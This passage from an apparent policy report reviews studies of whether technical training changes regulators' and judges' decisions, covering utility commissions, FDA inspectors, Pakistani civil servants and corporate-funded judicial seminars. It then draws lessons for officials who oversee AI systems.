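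The Pakistani survey provides the most direct evidence for this reply. The researchers showed officials a bar chart of unemployment rates in three districts and asked which district had the most unemployed people. Answering required the districts' populations, which the chart did not give. Only 17% of mid-career officials said they did not have enough information. The others were unlikely to ask for population figures, because they had not noticed they needed them.

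The officials also struggled with information they did have. They did no better than guessing when they were shown a table of harvests from farmers who had and had not planted a new seed. They ranked a lack of training in analysing data and applying research among the most serious barriers to using evidence. These findings weaken the claim that a lack of knowledge is not the problem, but they do not show that a course would solve it.

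The 737 MAX case also supports the reply. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA "did not ask enough questions" about pilot training and technical design. If an official had asked Boeing what had changed in MCAS since the company last described it, the official might have learned of the redesign a year before certification. But the FAA already employed people capable of asking that question. Requiring Boeing to report every significant change would have been more reliable than hoping one of them would think to ask.

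Few of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on AI bias. A regulator can cheaply test whether lack of knowledge is the reason by having an expert draft the questions for firms. If firms answer them, lack of knowledge was the obstacle, but if firms refuse and the regulator cannot compel them, it needs a change in the law.

The reply also doesn't establish how many people need the knowledge. A few specialists can write information requests for a whole agency, as the data unit at Britain's CMA did for its case teams. But every official who reads the answers needs to understand them well enough to notice when something is missing.

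## Whether training changes what regulators and policymakers decide

If a lack of knowledge partly limits oversight, a good course should change some of the decisions officials make afterwards. Few researchers have tested this. The best evidence comes from studies of energy pricing, drug factory inspections and a civil service academy in Pakistan. None of these studies concerns AI, but in all of them officials learned a technical subject and researchers then examined outcomes closer to the officials' work than quiz results.

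### How a commission sets a utility's profits

Gas and electricity companies often have no local competitor, so in the US and Canada a public utilities commission limits what they may charge. The commission works out a company's costs and adds a profit for its shareholders. The return on equity is this profit as a percentage of the money shareholders have invested. If shareholders have invested $1 billion and the commission allows a 10% return, customers pay enough for the company to make a $100 million profit each year.

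The US Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that this return should match what investors earn on other businesses with similar risks. Economists have a standard way of estimating it, the capital asset pricing model (CAPM):

expected return = risk-free rate + beta × market premium

The risk-free rate is what a safe investment such as a government bond pays. The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and beta measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. If government bonds pay 3% and the market premium is 6%, a utility with a beta of 0.6 should earn 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6%. A riskier utility with a beta of 0.9 should earn 8.4%.

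Most state commissions prefer a simpler method. They divide the company's dividend by its share price and add the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) point out in *The Utility of Finance* that these growth forecasts tend to be too high. Some exceed the expected growth rate of the whole economy. No company can grow that fast forever, because it would eventually become larger than the economy.

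In more than 800 decisions from 2005 to 2016, the returns that commissions allowed utilities had almost no relation to the risk premiums predicted by the capital asset pricing model. If commissions had followed the model, each extra percentage point of predicted premium would have raised the allowed return by one point. In some versions of the analysis, riskier utilities received slightly lower returns. Commissions allowed 10.1% on average and strongly preferred exactly 10%. The gap between allowed returns and government bond yields grew from about 5.5 points in 2005 to about 7.5 in 2016, although utility shares became less risky for most of that time.

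### One day of finance

The Institute for Regulatory Law & Economics, sponsored by a centre at the University of Colorado Law School, ran a week-long workshop for state commissioners and their staff almost every year between 2004 and 2016. The workshop did not cover finance until 2008, when the organisers added a day with six hours of lectures on the capital asset pricing model and on valuing future cash flows, illustrated with real rate cases.

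This change let Azgad-Tromer and Talley use commissions that attended only in the early years as a placebo group. Commissions that send people to an economics workshop may differ from those that don't, but a commission that attended in 2005 had shown the same interest without learning any finance. Twenty-nine commissions received the finance training at some point, six attended only in the early years, and 16 never attended.

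Azgad-Tromer and Talley then used a form of difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the training. The table shows the estimated shift in the general level of returns, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The last column includes only commissions that attended the workshop in some year. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factors held constant, besides state, year and type of case | Compared with all untrained commissions | Compared with untrained workshop attendees |
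|---|---|---|
| None | −26 | −37 |
| The utility's finances | −41 | −55* |
| The commission's make-up | −25 | −37 |
| Both | −41 | −54* |

All eight estimates are negative, but only two are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the size of the effect depends considerably on the comparison. Azgad-Tromer and Talley put the effect at around 50 basis points, which saves customers $5 million a year on $1 billion of equity. Even a tenth of that saving at a single utility would probably cover the cost of a day's teaching.

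The effect on a typical utility was probably smaller. The estimates in the table strictly apply to a utility with a predicted premium of zero, and trained commissions seemed to add slightly more for risk, which offsets part of the cut. For the utility with a beta of 0.6, the two significant estimates imply a fall of 25 to 28 basis points, or about $2.5 million to $2.8 million a year.

Training hardly improved the commissions' ability to tell risky utilities from safe ones. According to the CAPM, a utility with a beta of 0.9 should receive 180 basis points more than one with a beta of 0.6. In the comparison with the largest effect, untrained commissions gave the riskier utility about 9 basis points less, and trained ones gave it about 6 more. That change of about 15 basis points could easily be due to chance.

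The study therefore provides evidence of changed decisions, the third step from attendance to less harm. But commissions seem to have applied a stricter threshold. They became less generous to utilities in general, and telling them in a memo that utilities' returns were too high might have worked as well.

The result is tentative, partly because it comes from a preliminary draft. Talley taught the finance day every year, so he was evaluating his own course, and another teacher might not have had the same effect. Commissions also chose when to attend. If a new chair who wanted lower prices sent staff to the workshop, returns might have fallen even without the training, and a comparison with commissions that attended years earlier would not reveal this.

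On the other hand, a commission counted as trained from the year any one member or employee attended, even if that person had no part in later cases or soon left. The estimated effect is therefore probably smaller than the effect on a commission whose members all took the course.

How commissioners got their jobs seems to have mattered more than the training. Azgad-Tromer and Talley estimate that fully elected commissions set returns about 117 basis points lower than fully appointed ones, roughly twice the effect they attribute to the course. A likely reason is that elected commissioners answer to voters who pay the bills. However, the gap appears only in comparisons of each state with itself over time, so it depends on the states where the share of elected commissioners changed. Elected commissions did not follow the CAPM closely either, so electing commissioners seems to make them less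 generous without making them better at pricing risk.

The decisions to allow lower returns were not necessarily better. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2022), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, also found that regulators allow significantly higher returns than several benchmarks would suggest, which makes a cut more likely to be an improvement. But a commission might deliberately allow higher returns to help a utility afford spare generating capacity or to avoid rescuing it from bankruptcy. Azgad-Tromer and Talley acknowledge that following finance theory more closely could undermine such goals.

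### What drug inspectors found after their courses

Utility commissions decide a modest number of large cases, while inspectors make far more decisions, which gives researchers more data. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson examined 14,162 inspections of drug factories by 783 FDA investigators between 1990 and 2003. They recorded whether each inspection ended in "official action", the most serious of three possible results, which can mean a recall, a warning letter or the seizure of products.

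The FDA considered five drug courses especially important. Three of them had a noticeable effect on what inspectors did afterwards.

| Course | Change in the chance of official action |
|---|---|
| Industrial sterilisation | +26 percentage points |
| Pre-approval inspections | −22 percentage points |
| Manufacturing of active ingredients | −33 percentage points |

The figure for pre-approval inspections is the least certain of the three. Still, the pattern suggests that training did not simply make inspectors stricter, because that would have raised all three figures. If the courses were judged only by the violations inspectors found, the sterilisation course would look successful and the course on active ingredients would look harmful.

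The study shows that inspectors' decisions changed, but not whether they judged factories more accurately or only became more lenient. An inspector who learns how factories make active ingredients may realise that a practice that looks alarming is harmless, and so make fewer false accusations. Or the course may have made inspectors too ready to accept a manufacturer's explanation, so that they missed real faults. The inspection records don't show which happened because nobody independently checked the same factories. Researchers could get closer to an answer by finding out whether the factories that trained inspectors passed went on to have fewer recalls.

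The effects are also surprisingly large for single courses. The FDA did not assign the courses at random, and it might, for example, have sent inspectors on the sterilisation course because they were about to visit troublesome factories. Macher and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for the products each factory made and for the habits of the most active inspectors. The results held when they also controlled for differences between the factories inspected most often. But inspectors gain seniority and get different assignments over 14 years, and some of the effect of those changes could still be mistaken for an effect of training.

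Recent practice had a clearer effect. An inspector with ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to order official action than one with five, and an inspector with 15 was 24 points more likely. Inspections from 12 to 24 months earlier generally made no difference. Macher and colleagues suggest that inspectors forget what they do not use. If so, an AI regulator that trains 300 officers but gives each of them one AI case a year may lose much of the training's benefit before the officers need it.

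Inspectors also differed widely in strictness. The strictest raised the chance of official action by 44 percentage points compared with the average inspector. The FDA tried to vary which inspectors visited which factories, to stop them becoming too close to the firms, so a factory's result depended partly on which inspector came. Some manufacturers told the researchers that this discouraged them from improving their production methods, because a factory that changed nothing could at least argue that the last inspector had approved its methods. Training that made inspectors' judgments more alike would therefore have some value even if it did not make them more accurate on average.

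Research on restaurant inspections suggests that agencies can change what inspectors find without training them, by sending a different inspector. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections in Florida between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than returning inspectors on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this partly to inspectors having different thresholds for reporting violations and partly to fresh eyes. The fresh-eyes effect is closer to better detection, because a newcomer notices problems, such as a blocked sink, that a regular visitor has stopped seeing.

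In an earlier paper, *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* (2014), Jin and Lee studied a handheld device that reminded Florida's restaurant inspectors of about 1,000 possible violations. Inspectors who used it found 11% more violations. Its use was also correlated with fewer outbreaks of food poisoning linked to restaurants. Although this is only a correlation, it comes closer to showing reduced harm than the other studies do. A checklist suits kitchens because the ways a kitchen can be dirty are well known. Inspectors of AI systems could use one for familiar faults, such as a missing test report, but it would not help them with a kind of failure that nobody has listed yet.

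### A book on cause and effect

Unlike the studies of commissions and inspectors, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) used a lottery to assign training. Econometrics is the use of statistics to answer economic questions, and the course concentrated on how to tell whether a policy caused a result or merely coincided with it. An AI regulator needs a similar skill when a company presents a study as evidence that its product is safe.

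The participants were about 200 new Pakistani civil servants. They were known as deputy ministers, and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls them senior, but they had just entered the service through an examination that about 15,000 people take each year. They were training for jobs advising ministers and carrying out policy.

In October 2020 each of them chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introductory econometrics textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel that served as a placebo. A lottery then decided which book they received. Those who asked for econometrics had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who asked for self-help had a 15% chance. Accounting for these choices allowed Mehmood and colleagues to separate the effect of the training from the effect of being interested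 in it.

Both groups then wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and another 1,500 words on how they would apply it in their jobs. A few months later they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it. The best essays won vouchers worth up to $150, and the workshop counted for 5% of what the recruits needed to graduate. Because the self-help group had the same assignments, deadlines, prizes and attention, differences between the groups should come from what the books taught.

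About six months after the training began, the econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in the academy's examination on research methods and 0.5 higher in the one on public policy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained recruit would have beaten about 79% of the comparison group in the first and 69% in the second. The trained recruits' teamwork scores did not change. The academy set these examinations for its own purposes, so the recruits were not just giving the answers the researchers wanted.

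The training also worked about equally well whether people had asked for the self-help book or for econometrics, and whether their mathematics was weaker or stronger. The first finding matters for any government considering a compulsory course, because evaluations of voluntary courses cannot show what reluctant officials would learn.

Other randomised trials have found that officials learn from much less intensive courses. In *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), officials in Latin America and the Caribbean who took a test after an online course in behavioural economics scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than those who took it before. In *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, Kayani and Shah (2026) gave about 180 Pakistani judges four hours of economics and found a significant improvement in test answers in at least one version of their analysis. Both trials tested knowledge and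 reasoning, and neither followed participants back to their work.

### Exercises and real budget requests

In May 2021, Mehmood and colleagues also tested the recruits' decisions by asking how much public money they would spend on different kinds of information about deworming schoolchildren. Compared with the self-help group, the econometrics group offered about four times as much for the results of a randomised trial and a third less for figures that only compared incomes in schools with and without deworming. The two groups offered similar amounts for a senior official's advice.

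The trained recruits valued the stronger kind of data more and the weaker kind less, as the book teaches. If they had only become keener on numbers, they would have offered more for both. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that training improved the ability to tell stronger data from weaker. However, the recruits were only stating what they would pay in an exercise, and could easily have offered more public money than they would really spend.

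The recruits also had to choose between a deworming programme and computer labs for the schools of Kuchlak, a small city in Balochistan. Officials of similar rank faced the same choice at the time. The researchers suggested the computer labs to counter any wish to please them. They then showed everyone the results of a 20-year study in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13%, and asked again.

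On average, the recruits had expected deworming to raise earnings by about 5%. After seeing the study, the econometrics group moved their estimates towards 13%, and the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came from people who had expected less than 13%, which makes sense, since the study gave the others no reason to think better of deworming. The self-help group saw the same study and barely responded. A few even revised their estimates in the wrong direction.

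Those results came from an exercise, but the researchers later looked at what the recruits did in their jobs. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), in slides also titled *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, report that one year after the training, the econometrics group were twice as likely as the others to recommend money for deworming and recommended three times as much. These recommendations were requests for support from the Finance Ministry, according to the trial registration, which has the same title (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022). The training had no effect on requests to renovate schools and orphanages, so the econometrics group had not simply become more willing to ask for money.

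This is stronger evidence than the exercise, because an official who makes a poor request risks their reputation. It shows that a course can change officials' decisions at work a year later, at least when they have also seen a relevant study. It does not show whether the ministry granted the money or whether any child received treatment.

Registering a trial is meant to stop researchers from choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results, but this registration gives less protection than usual. Chen and colleagues registered the trial in December 2022, and Mehmood (2022) had already described the doubling and tripling in the abstract for a conference that June. The researchers may well have planned to use the budget requests from the start, but the registration cannot prove it.

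A more important limit is that everyone saw a strong study. The econometrics group responded to it, but people who had only learned to trust anything described as a randomised evaluation might have done the same. A company seeking approval for an AI system could exploit that trust with a randomised trial that was too small or measured the wrong thing. To find out whether trained officials would be misled by such a trial, researchers would have to show some of them a good study and others a poor one.

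The recruits also received much more training than most governments offer. They read a whole book, wrote 3,000 words about it and received grades that could affect their careers. The result is little evidence about the effect of a one-hour online module like Britain's for civil servants. It is more relevant to academies that train new regulators and judges, since they already have their students' time and can count an essay toward their grades.

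### Telling officials instead of training them

Information without training changed almost nothing for the self-help group in Pakistan, but it did much better in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with local governments in 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy of sending such letters. The mayors did not need a course in statistics to act on the research.

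In another of the experiments, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of research and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, so they already had some ability to judge evidence. But they did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries, and a mayor deciding what will work in a poor town should care where a study took place.

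The difference between the two countries probably comes more from the decisions than from the people making them. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor has the authority to send one, and it brings in extra revenue within a year. Deworming competes with other uses of the same money and takes 20 years to raise anyone's earnings, and the recruits had just read a suggestion that they choose computers. A mayor can try a letter with little understanding of research, but an official has to believe a study quite firmly before giving up a computer lab for deworming.

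Some AI oversight decisions involve a known problem, while others require officials to find the problem themselves. If testers discover that a common fraud detector fails on claims written in Welsh, a one-page bulletin telling benefits offices to check those claims by hand should be enough. A bulletin is far less useful to an official judging a safety study that nobody else has reviewed, because no one can say in advance what is wrong with it. Training is most valuable for decisions like this, where researchers know the least about whether it works.

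A follow-up trial in Pakistan may help to fill this gap. Mehmood and colleagues gave half of 230 tax officers the econometrics training. They also gave every officer a one-page summary of research on tax reminder letters, the same policy as in Brazil. A lottery decided whether the summary described a randomised trial or a study that showed only a correlation. If training helps officers tell strong evidence from weak, trained officers should respond more than untrained ones to the trial but not to the weaker study. If it only makes them more enthusiastic about research, they should respond more to both.

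The trial measures the letters the officers send and the tax they collect, so it could show effects on both their decisions and the results of those decisions. As of January 2023, the researchers had collected the data but not yet analysed them. J-PAL's *Teaching the Tax Man* describes a separate randomised trial in Tanzania that is testing whether training tax collectors makes people more likely to pay.

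## Whether training improves decisions or moves them towards the teacher's view

When utility commissions learned finance, they moved towards the returns that their teacher considered accurate. That was an improvement only if the teacher was right, which students often struggle to judge. The risk that they will adopt a mistaken view is greater when whoever pays for the course has an interest in their decisions. The most detailed evidence comes from an economics course that almost half of America's federal judges took between 1976 and 1998.

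### A course for judges at a beachside hotel

Henry Manne, a legal scholar and leading figure in the law and economics movement, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. Members of the movement use economics to predict the effects of legal rules, and generally prefer rules that make the economy more efficient. The institute's course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. Judges attended six days a week, sometimes from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., and studied prices, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics.

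The Law and Economics Center, which ran the course, paid for the judges' hotel and invited their families. Much of its money came from companies and pro-business foundations. Manne later recalled that he asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust law, and that all eleven paid. The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* cites a Washington Post report that the centre had 105 corporate contributors by 1980, including Exxon, Ford and Pfizer. Many of these companies regularly had cases in the federal courts.

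Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges whom particular donors wanted to influence. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on chance, which later helped researchers estimate the course's effects.

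### How the judges' decisions changed

In *Ideas Have Consequences* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026), Ash, Chen and Naidu used difference-in-differences to compare judges with colleagues on the same court who attended the training earlier or later. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions already differed and were moving in a different direction. Federal courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should receive similar ones.

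The appeals data cover 1970 to 2005, and the trial-court data on criminal sentences cover 1992 to 2003. The table shows the main short-run estimates from Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), the manuscript of the article, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Decision | Change after the course, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vote against a labour or environmental agency | +16 | +3 to +29 |
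| Conservative vote in an economic case | +30 | +5 to +56 |
| Conservative vote in any other case | +6 | −9 to +20 |
| Prison sentence, all crimes | +6 | +1 to +12 |
| Prison sentence, crimes other than drug crimes | +8 | +2 to +14 |
| Prison sentence, drug crimes | +5 | −5 to +15 |

The estimate for agency votes was between 16 and 17 points in all four versions of the main analysis. The estimate for conservative votes in economic cases is much less reliable because it comes from only 800 observations.

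After the course, the judges' opinions also moved closer to the vocabulary of law and economics, which includes words such as "efficiency", "deterrence" and "externality" (a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders). Ash and colleagues used software to measure how closely each opinion resembled this vocabulary, and found a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations. The shift was larger before 1987, when these ideas were newer to judges.

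Other signs of better judging did not improve. After the course, judges used no more statistical language, and possibly less, although they had studied statistics, and later judges did not cite their opinions more often. Both measures are rough, since a judge can understand a statistical study without writing about it, and citations also depend on a case's subject. But if the course had mainly made judges better at weighing evidence, at least one of the two might have risen.

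The change in sentencing is surprising because the course did not emphasise criminal law. Some economists in the movement argued that heavy penalties deter crime when the police catch few offenders. But learning economics could also have made judges more lenient, by drawing their attention to what prison costs taxpayers and prisoners' families. Ash and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker for drug crimes because Friedman, who taught on the course, argued for legalising drugs. That is possible, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

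### How far to trust the estimates

The study can measure only short-run effects, because every judge in the comparison eventually took the course, leaving no untrained group to compare them with decades later. The main estimates cover up to six years after the course for appeals court judges and up to four for trial court judges.

The agency result has a more serious weakness. Judges had begun voting against agencies more often in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were already changing. When Ash et al. allow for either the share of each judge's colleagues who had already attended or each judge's own trend over time, this earlier trend disappears but the jump after the course remains. The course therefore probably had some effect, but it could be well below 16 points.

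Some of the results also depend on how the researchers weight cases. The main estimates give each judge equal weight in each year, however many cases the judge heard. The effects on language and agency votes do not hold when every case counts equally, although they do hold when Ash and colleagues only limit the most extreme weights. The effect on prison sentences holds either way.

Antitrust should have been the best test, because Manne had stressed it to donors. But the short-run analysis had only about 100 antitrust cases, and most of its estimates are too imprecise to show whether judges became more lenient towards companies.

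A 2018 draft of the same research, reported on by The Intercept, gave quite different figures. It put the effect on agency votes at about 5 points and attributed 28% to 42% of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course. The 2024 manuscript attributes about 10% of that rise to the course. The direction of the effects is therefore more credible than their size.

Some of the effect may also have come from later contact with the centre, which sent judges further material and invited them to other events. Judges who had attended were more likely to hire clerks from George Mason University's law school, the centre's home since the 1980s, and those clerks may have influenced their opinions.

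### Sound economics or a selective syllabus

These results may mean that judges learned sound economics and applied it. The course taught only mainstream economics, and judges appointed by both parties praised it. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the lecturers had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but said the course had taught him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain. A study that found fewer appeals from trained judges' antitrust rulings also supports this interpretation. More votes against the agencies would be an improvement if agencies had been imposing rules whose costs far exceeded their benefits and judges had been too ready to accept them.

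The other reading is that a selective syllabus shifted policy. George Priest, who taught on the course, recalled that Manne "did not provide for too much balance" and kept liberal economists to subjects such as supply and demand. Paul Samuelson could choose his own topic, but usually lectured on personal investment. According to The Intercept, the centre's annual reports described the course as an objective view of economics with "favorable implications for private property and free markets".

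Training can be accurate but selective. In one lecture, Armen Alchian asked judges to imagine a capsule that, when crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he would not crush it, because poor Black residents would then pay $20 a month more in rent. Cleaner air does tend to raise rents, but a judge also needs to know how much illness the dirty air causes and whether the city could compensate tenants. A judge who learned only about the rents could become too sceptical of environmental rules.

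Selective teaching can work even on students who know what the teacher wants. Ash and colleagues explain this with a model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, in which one person chooses what evidence to produce but must report it honestly. Suppose a regulator faces 100 AI systems, of which 30 are safe, and approves a system only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no other information, it blocks all 100. The developers then choose a test that all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass, and they report every result truthfully.

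The regulator knows that the test is lenient and that half the systems that pass are safe, so it approves all 60. Before the test, it blocked all 100 systems and was right about the 70 unsafe ones. Afterwards, it is right about 30 of the systems it approves and all 40 it blocks, which is again 70. The evidence has changed 60 decisions without making the regulator right more often. A teacher who chooses which honest studies to present can have the same effect.

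We cannot tell from the judges' voting records whether the course improved their decisions or moved them towards the teacher's view. Suppose a judge voted against agencies in 30 of 100 cases before the course and in 46 of 100 similar cases afterwards. The records would look the same whether the 16 extra votes all corrected old mistakes or were all new mistakes.

Researchers would need an agreed standard of a correct ruling to choose between the readings. An economist might call a ruling correct if it upholds only rules whose benefits exceed their costs. A lawyer might call it correct if it follows the statute, and Congress may have wanted safer workplaces even where the costs exceed the benefits. A panel of experts would have to choose between these standards before marking the rulings, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that choice.

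Henry Butler, a former director of the course, used to tell judges that if they were doing their jobs right, there should not be "many different results" in their cases. By that standard, a 16-point shift is awkward for the course's defenders, because it means either that many judges had been deciding these cases badly or that the course did more than help them understand the law.

In AI oversight, it is hard to tell whether training improved officials' decisions or moved them towards the teacher's view only on some questions. An evaluator can check whether officials correctly work out if most of the people a fraud detector flags are innocent, because the answer is a matter of arithmetic. But there is no agreed answer to how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. If officials become more permissive or more cautious on that question after a course, the change is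 evidence that the teacher influenced them, but it doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

### A trial with an answer key

Kayani and Shah's experiment avoided some of these problems. A short economics course seemed to improve the test answers of Pakistani judges. The judges, all from one province, took the course online on 15 and 16 December 2025. They first took a test of economic and legal reasoning. A randomly chosen half then took a test of "judicial rationality" before the training, and the others took it afterwards. The instructor did not know who was in which group.

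Random assignment stopped keener judges from choosing their own group, as they might have in the American study. The multiple-choice test also had an answer key, which American rulings lack. But if the lessons and the test reflect the same view of economics, judges can score higher just by adopting that view.

The test also came immediately after the training, and judges in the second group might have heard about the questions from colleagues who had already answered them. Kayani and Shah recommend repeating the study with more questions, a different training design and a more controlled setting.

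Some proponents of economics training for judges see it as a way to strengthen judicial independence, since a judge who reasons well should be harder to pressure. The American experience suggests a danger, because whoever writes the syllabus gains some influence over the judges. A stronger test of the training would give trained and untrained judges realistic case files containing planted errors. Economists who disagree about regulation would first have to agree that each one was an error.

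### Technology companies and competition officials

George Mason University also houses the Global Antitrust Institute, which teaches economics to judges and competition officials from many countries. The institute says its courses have reached more than 250 foreign judges and over 230 enforcement officials. One course in Huntington Beach, California, had 32 enforcers from more than 12 countries. The institute resumed its five-day course for competition officials in December 2022, after a two-year break.

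The institute's disclosed corporate donors have included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Qualcomm and Visa, according to a letter to the Chief Justice published by Senator Whitehouse's office (2022). All five had been the subject of antitrust investigations or lawsuits. In the letter, one senator and two members of the House of Representatives argue that the seminars amount to "judicial lobbying". They cite a former chief competition economist at the European Commission who attended a seminar and told The New York Times that it gave a one-sided view.

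Nearly 60 American federal judges also attended the institute's antitrust seminars over several years, in places including Hawaii, Portugal and Florence, and many of them now oversee major antitrust cases, according to The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025).

The donors' interest is clear, but these facts do not show that the courses changed any decision. The letter quotes an economist who said that nobody would pay for the seminars without thinking they had an effect. But companies sometimes pay for things that don't work, and a donor might mainly want goodwill or contact with officials. Testing whether the courses changed decisions would require a study like the one by Ash and colleagues, comparing competition officials' decisions before and after they attended.

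The institute says it promotes "economically-informed decision making". Its teachers have included former leaders of both US federal antitrust agencies and a former chief economist of one of them. Manne defended his earlier course as nonpartisan and argued that it helped judges with complex economic questions they already had to decide. Most of the judges The Washington Post quoted in 1980 said they had not known about the corporate money and that it would not affect their rulings.

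Expertise is a good reason to listen to these teachers. A small competition authority may have nobody who can teach the economics of online platforms, and a free course could help its officials catch mistakes in a company's argument. But the complaint about selection applies even when the teachers are experts, since Manne's lecturers were eminent too.

### AI companies as teachers

An AI company may want both to sell its products to officials and to influence how they regulate it. In July 2025 the British government announced an agreement under which Google Cloud would help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. Civil servants may learn a lot from a company about using its tools, but they are less likely to learn when a rival's tool, or no tool, would be better. They will still need someone else to teach them to assess the company's claims.

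U.S. Courts' *Report of Privately Funded Seminars* (2026) contains a smaller example. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools for legal research, helped to fund New York University's 2023 seminar for new appeals judges. A company employee taught the session on research tools and the use of AI. He may have known more about the subject than anyone else available, but the judges would have benefited from a second teacher with no commercial interest in it. In 2024 the university's law librarian joined him for the session on legal research.

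AI companies also take part in discussions of law that affects them. In February 2025, while OpenAI was defending copyright lawsuits, one of its employees spoke on a panel about AI competition and copyright at a George Mason antitrust symposium. The other speakers included two academics and a Federal Trade Commission official, so the audience did not depend on OpenAI alone. A single panel talk is also far less likely to shape an official's thinking than a two-week course.

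These examples show that AI companies fund and teach some training, but not how common this is or whether it makes officials more lenient. As with the privately funded fellows in Congress, it is unclear whether the money changes the advice.

### Disclosure rules

The main American safeguard is disclosure. Since 2007, an organisation that pays more than a set amount, now $525, for a federal judge's expenses at an educational seminar has had to report the topics, speakers and sources of funding. The judge must check that the organisation has reported, and then file a separate report within 30 days of the seminar. The rule does not cover some providers, such as state bar associations and the National Judicial College.

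U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2025) explains why the courts chose disclosure over a ban on company-funded courses for judges. Judges need to learn about science, economics and other subjects, and the publicly funded Federal Judicial Center will probably never have the money to meet every judge's needs. The policy also says that nobody should censor what judges learn. Disclosure lets the parties to a case find out whether their judge has recently attended a company-funded course.

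An exception weakens the rule considerably. Organisations must name donors who gave money for a particular course or for educating judges in general, but if they fund a course from general gifts, they only have to name themselves as the source. Thomson Reuters therefore appears as a funder of the New York University seminar, while almost every George Mason entry since 2023 names only the George Mason University Foundation. Those entries don't show which companies gave the foundation money.

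Organisations also do not have to disclose how much they spent or which judges came, according to U.S. Courts' *FAQs*. The rule does not cover a legal programme for judges and lawyers from Asia, even if the programme pays American judges to speak. It would not normally require disclosure of who paid for a course for foreign competition officials either, so the officials' own governments would have to require it.

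NPR (2024) found compliance problems with both the reports that judges file after seminars and their annual financial disclosures. The members of Congress who wrote to the Chief Justice wanted organisations to publish the judges' names, the value of their travel and meals, and all major donors, which would make conflicts of interest easier to find.

Even full disclosure would leave part of the problem unsolved. In the example of the 100 AI systems, the regulator knew who had chosen the test, but knowing this did not make it right more often. Similarly, a student can learn from a list of donors that a course may be slanted, but not what the teacher left out.

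### Public funding and mixed faculties

Public funding removes a company's direct influence over a course. The Federal Judicial Center already offers judges publicly funded courses, and a government could pay universities to teach regulators. But a ministry that wants the public sector to adopt AI quickly may commission a course that focuses on saving time and barely covers refusing a purchase. An agency could reduce this risk by letting a university or its own training academy choose the syllabus without a minister's approval.

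A mixed faculty addresses a course's omissions more directly, but only if the teachers disagree about the same subject. Manne's course had both Friedman and Samuelson, but it still lacked balance if Samuelson talked about investments while others taught regulation. By contrast, all five teachers of the 16 sessions in the Global Antitrust Institute's 2022 Maui course came from George Mason, according to one judge's filing (U.S. Courts, *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report*, 2024).

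George Mason has also run more balanced events for judges. At its 2025 symposium on civil justice, lawyers who usually represent companies shared panels with lawyers who sue them, and a consumer advocate joined a discussion of consumer protection. In August 2024 its Law and Economics Center invited Daniel Chen, one of the economists who studied the Manne course, to lecture judges on AI in the courts. The U.S. Courts report lists the George Mason University Foundation as the only funder of both events, so a course's funding source does not determine how varied its teachers are.

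An AI regulator could apply the same idea to its own training. A developer's engineer and an independent tester could teach from the same safety report, and each could explain what the other had missed. Before adopting a course, the regulator could pay a critic of the provider to spend a day reading the syllabus and listing what it omits.

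## Whether a short course is enough for technically hard cases

Even a balanced course may be too short. An official who has spent two weeks on economics or two days on AI may be able to follow an ordinary dispute but not a disagreement between two experts about a statistical model. American judges are a good group for studying this limit, because they rule on economics, engineering and medicine without specialising in any of them.

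### Antitrust appeals after an economics course

In antitrust cases, a judge often has to answer an economic question, such as whether a merger would raise prices. When an American Bar Association task force surveyed 42 antitrust economists, only 24% thought judges "usually" understood the economic issues in a case. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) cites this survey and tests whether basic economics courses help judges.

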